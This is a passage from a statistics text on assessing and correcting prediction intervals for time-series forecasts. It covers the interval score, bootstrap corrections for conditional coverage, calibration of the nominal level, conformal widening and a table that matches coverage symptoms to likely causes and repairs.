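Coverage alone does not show whether one interval is better than another, because a long enough interval covers everything. The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the length. For limits $L$ and $U$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$(U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(L - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - U)\,\mathbf{1}(y > U),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The one-step 95% interval from the AR(1) example runs from −0.76 to 3.16. If the next value is 1, the score is the length, 3.92. If it is 3.5, the interval misses by 0.34 and the score is $3.92 + 40 \times 0.34 = 17.5$.

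The score is proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they actually believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). In the AR(1) example, the expected score is 4.68 for the correct interval, 5.14 for one 20% too short, and 4.95 for one 20% too long. A single miss can add 13.6 points, much more than these gaps, so comparing two methods also takes many forecasts.

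Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend reporting the length and the two penalties separately, since a larger penalty on one side points to a bias. They compared a seasonal ARIMA model with a non-parametric method on US influenza forecasts. The nominal 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes for the ARIMA model and 100% for the non-parametric method. The non-parametric method scored better even though its coverage was further from 80%, because the intervals were about equally long and only the ARIMA model was penalized for misses. The score therefore helps in choosing between intervals, while the coverage counts help in finding what is wrong with one.

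### Coverage of the one interval in hand

Both checks estimate average coverage, not the conditional coverage of a single interval. *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* (Zhang and Politis, 2021) studies how often a single interval's conditional coverage reaches the nominal level. Its setting is linear regression with independent errors and predictors that are not past values of the series.

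An interval with exactly 95% average coverage still covers less than 95% in many samples. If the errors are normal with known variance, the interval is widened to allow for estimation error. The extra width is enough when the point forecast is within one standard deviation of its estimation error from the true conditional mean, which happens in about 68% of samples.

The residual bootstrap does worse because it also has to estimate the error distribution. In large samples, the gap between the true coverage and the bootstrap's estimate of it is approximately normal and centred on zero. The interval therefore undercovers in about half of all samples, although the shortfalls shrink as the sample grows. Refitting and the predictive root do not change this, since the result is for a bootstrap that uses both.

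Their repair raises the nominal level by an amount that another layer of resampling determines:

1. Run the predictive-root bootstrap and find $c$, the 95th percentile of the absolute roots. The uncorrected interval is the forecast plus or minus $c$.
2. Draw a new artificial sample from the residuals and re-estimate the coefficients on it.
3. Compute the share of that sample's own errors that lie within $\pm c$. Subtract the share of newly simulated prediction errors, made with the re-estimated coefficients, that lie within $\pm c$. The difference shows how far a sample of this size can misjudge coverage.
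4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and take the 85th percentile of the differences.
5. Add this percentile to 95%, and use the roots' percentile at the new level as the half-length of the interval.

The interval should then have at least 95% conditional coverage in 85% of samples, or in another share that the forecaster chooses. The table shows the share of simulated samples in which the interval reached 95% conditional coverage, for a regression with 15 coefficients and normal errors.

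| Observations | Residual bootstrap | With predictive residuals | Repair, ordinary residuals | Repair, predictive residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.3% | 87.1% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 19.3% | 80.2% | 90.9% | 99.7% |
| 400 | 34.4% | 64.5% | 87.9% | 96.0% |
| 1,600 | 44.3% | 55.3% | 84.4% | 90.2% |

One uncorrected method approaches 50% from above and the other from below. In small samples, the correction makes a typical interval much longer than necessary. With 100 observations and ordinary residuals, it raises the 45th percentile of conditional coverage from 92.5% to 97.8%.

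Zhang and Politis expect the idea to extend to autoregression but leave the details to later work. The reason for the shortfall surely carries over, because a time-series bootstrap also estimates its limits from a finite set of residuals. The short-series simulations by Novo and Sánchez-Sellero showed the same kind of shortfall. The proof does not carry over directly, because the predictors in an autoregression are built from past innovations. A forecaster who wants this kind of protection could use the simulation check, which already gives a conditional coverage for every artificial series, and raise the nominal level until 85% of the series reach 95% coverage. This procedure is an extrapolation from the regression result and has not been proved to work.

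### Calibrating the nominal level

If the simulation check shows that a nominal 95% interval covers 92%, the obvious correction is to ask for a higher nominal level. Rudolf Beran proposed a systematic version in 1990, which Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, set out for parametric models in general. For an autoregression it works as follows:

1. Generate an artificial series from the fitted model and re-estimate the coefficients on it.
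2. Simulate one future value from the end of the artificial series, using the original coefficients.
3. Compute $u^*$, the probability that the re-estimated model gives to values below that future value.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 1,000 times and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $u^*$.
5. Use these two numbers as the levels for the real interval.

Without estimation error, $u^*$ would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and step 4 would return 2.5% and 97.5%. Estimation error makes future values land in the model's tails too often. For an AR(1) with a constant, 25 observations and normal innovations, the levels from regression theory are about 1.2% and 98.8%. A plug-in interval with a nominal level of 97.6% therefore covers about 95% of one-step-ahead values.

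Beran proved that, under regularity conditions, calibration reduces the coverage error from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. With calibration, doubling the length of the series cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half.

Calibration needs a forecast distribution with usable tails. In a short series, the fixed-parameter bootstrap doesn't provide them one step ahead, but drawing normal innovations or slightly smoothing the residuals avoids the problem. Calibrating a refitting bootstrap instead takes a million refits, or about 15 minutes for 50 observations at the speeds given earlier. Calibration also relies on the simulation's assumption that the fitted model is right, and a more precise simulation doesn't change that.

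### Widening by past forecast errors

Conformal prediction sets the width from past forecast errors, so it can allow for a wrong model. In its simplest form, the forecaster fits the model to the early part of the series, forecasts the rest in time order, and sorts the $m$ absolute errors from smallest to largest. The interval is the next forecast plus or minus the error with rank $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. At a nominal 95%, this is the 38th of 39 errors or the largest of 19, and with fewer than 19 the interval is infinite. Setting the upper and lower limits separately at this level takes at least 39 errors. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a version for several horizons, with a separate set of errors for each.

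If the errors are exchangeable, the method guarantees at least the nominal coverage on average, for any sample size and forecasting model. Exchangeability means that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged (Randahl, Hjort and Williams 2026, *pintervals*). The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among all $m+1$ errors.

Time series generally break this condition because their order matters. Errors several steps ahead are correlated, so one large error tends to follow another. When a crisis begins after calm years, the next error is far more likely to be the largest so far than the smallest. The guarantee then holds only approximately. For series with short memory, Zhai and colleagues bound the error in average coverage and show that, under further conditions, it shrinks with the square root of the number of past errors.

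*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) groups the remedies into three kinds: giving some past errors more weight, updating the set of errors as new ones arrive, and adjusting the target level. Adaptive conformal inference, which *TRACE-CRC* (2026) credits to Gibbs and Candès, adjusts the level. With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.02, a miss lowers the rate used for the next interval from 5% to 3.1%, and a hit raises it to 5.1%. Coverage averages out to the target in the long run, although it can be poor for a while after a sudden change.

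None of this ensures conditional coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) notes that a method guaranteeing it in finite samples, without assumptions about the distribution, may have to return uninformative intervals. In a regression experiment with 400 observations, Zhang and Politis found that standard conformal intervals reached 95% conditional coverage in only 25% of samples.

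A forecaster can also apply the idea to an existing bootstrap interval. Parrella and Wu (2026) did so in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, for the volatility of stock returns over the next 5 or 20 trading days. Their model feeds the estimates of GARCH-type models into a neural network, and a forward bootstrap with fixed parameters gives the interval. They compute intervals at a series of past dates and score each one. The score is zero if the interval covered the outcome, and otherwise the size of the miss divided by the interval's length. They then extend the current interval on each side by its length times the 95th percentile of the scores. If that percentile is 0.1, an interval of length 12 grows by 1.2 on each side. The adjustment never shortens an interval.

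The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the ARMA-mean version of the model. The simulated series have 250 observations and heavy-tailed GARCH innovations. The last column averages coverage over 16 settings from four US stock indices between 2020 and 2025.

| Interval | Simulated, 5 days | Simulated, 20 days | Stock indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shocks | 88.4% | 80.2% | 85.6% |
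| Resampled residuals | 91.4% | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| Normal shocks, widened | 92.2% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| Resampled residuals, widened | 93.0% | 88.2% | 88.6% |

Each simulated figure has a standard error of 1 to 2 points. Both changes help, but the intervals still undercover, most of all at 20 days. On the stock indices, a version with a simple rolling mean did better. With both changes, its coverage rose from 91.1% to 92.5% and its intervals became 7% longer.

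The widening is based on little data. For 250 observations and a 20-day horizon, the 31 scores come from the last 50 days, which contain only two full non-overlapping 20-day periods. Those days were also used to fit the model, so the past misses are probably too small. Parrella and Wu acknowledge that their scores are not exchangeable and attribute part of the remaining shortfall in coverage to estimation error. They suggest bootstrapping the predictive root, which requires retraining the network on every artificial series. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026) builds intervals this way for a simpler kind of network.

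Calibration suits a short series whose model seems right, because it needs only the data used to fit the model, while conformal widening suits a longer series whose model is doubtful. In either case, the corrected interval must be tested on a fresh stretch of data, not on the errors used to set its width.

### From symptom to repair

Correcting the interval's width does not fix the cause of the poor coverage, so it is worth looking for the cause first. In the table, "simulated" refers to the check on the fitted model and "held-out" to the check on real data.

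| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated and held-out coverage both low, even one step ahead | Short series: too few residuals, residuals too small, estimation error | Predictive residuals with the predictive root, or random weights; calibration |
| Coverage falls as the horizon grows, with misses above after peaks and below after troughs | Persistence underestimated | Bias-corrected coefficients, before and inside the bootstrap |
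| Simulated coverage good, held-out coverage low at most dates | Wrong or uncertain model | Re-selecting the order in each replicate, pooling models, conformal widening |
| Misses almost all on one side, throughout the test period | Skewed innovations treated as normal | Resampled residuals |
| Misses more frequent as the series rises | Shocks that grow with the level | Log or Box–Cox transformation |
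| Misses in the same months each year | Missing seasonality | Seasonal terms |
| Misses clustered in turbulent periods, on both sides | Changing variance | A variance equation inside the bootstrap |
| A recent run of misses on one side | Shift in level | Refitting with a level shift |
| Coverage well above nominal, with very long intervals | Past outliers or a past break | Downweighting outliers, or a variable for the break |
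| Coverage far below nominal, and lower still in longer series | Confidence interval, or spread of point forecasts, used as a prediction interval | Simulated futures that include new innovations |
| Small shortfall with no pattern | Possibly chance | More forecast dates before any change |
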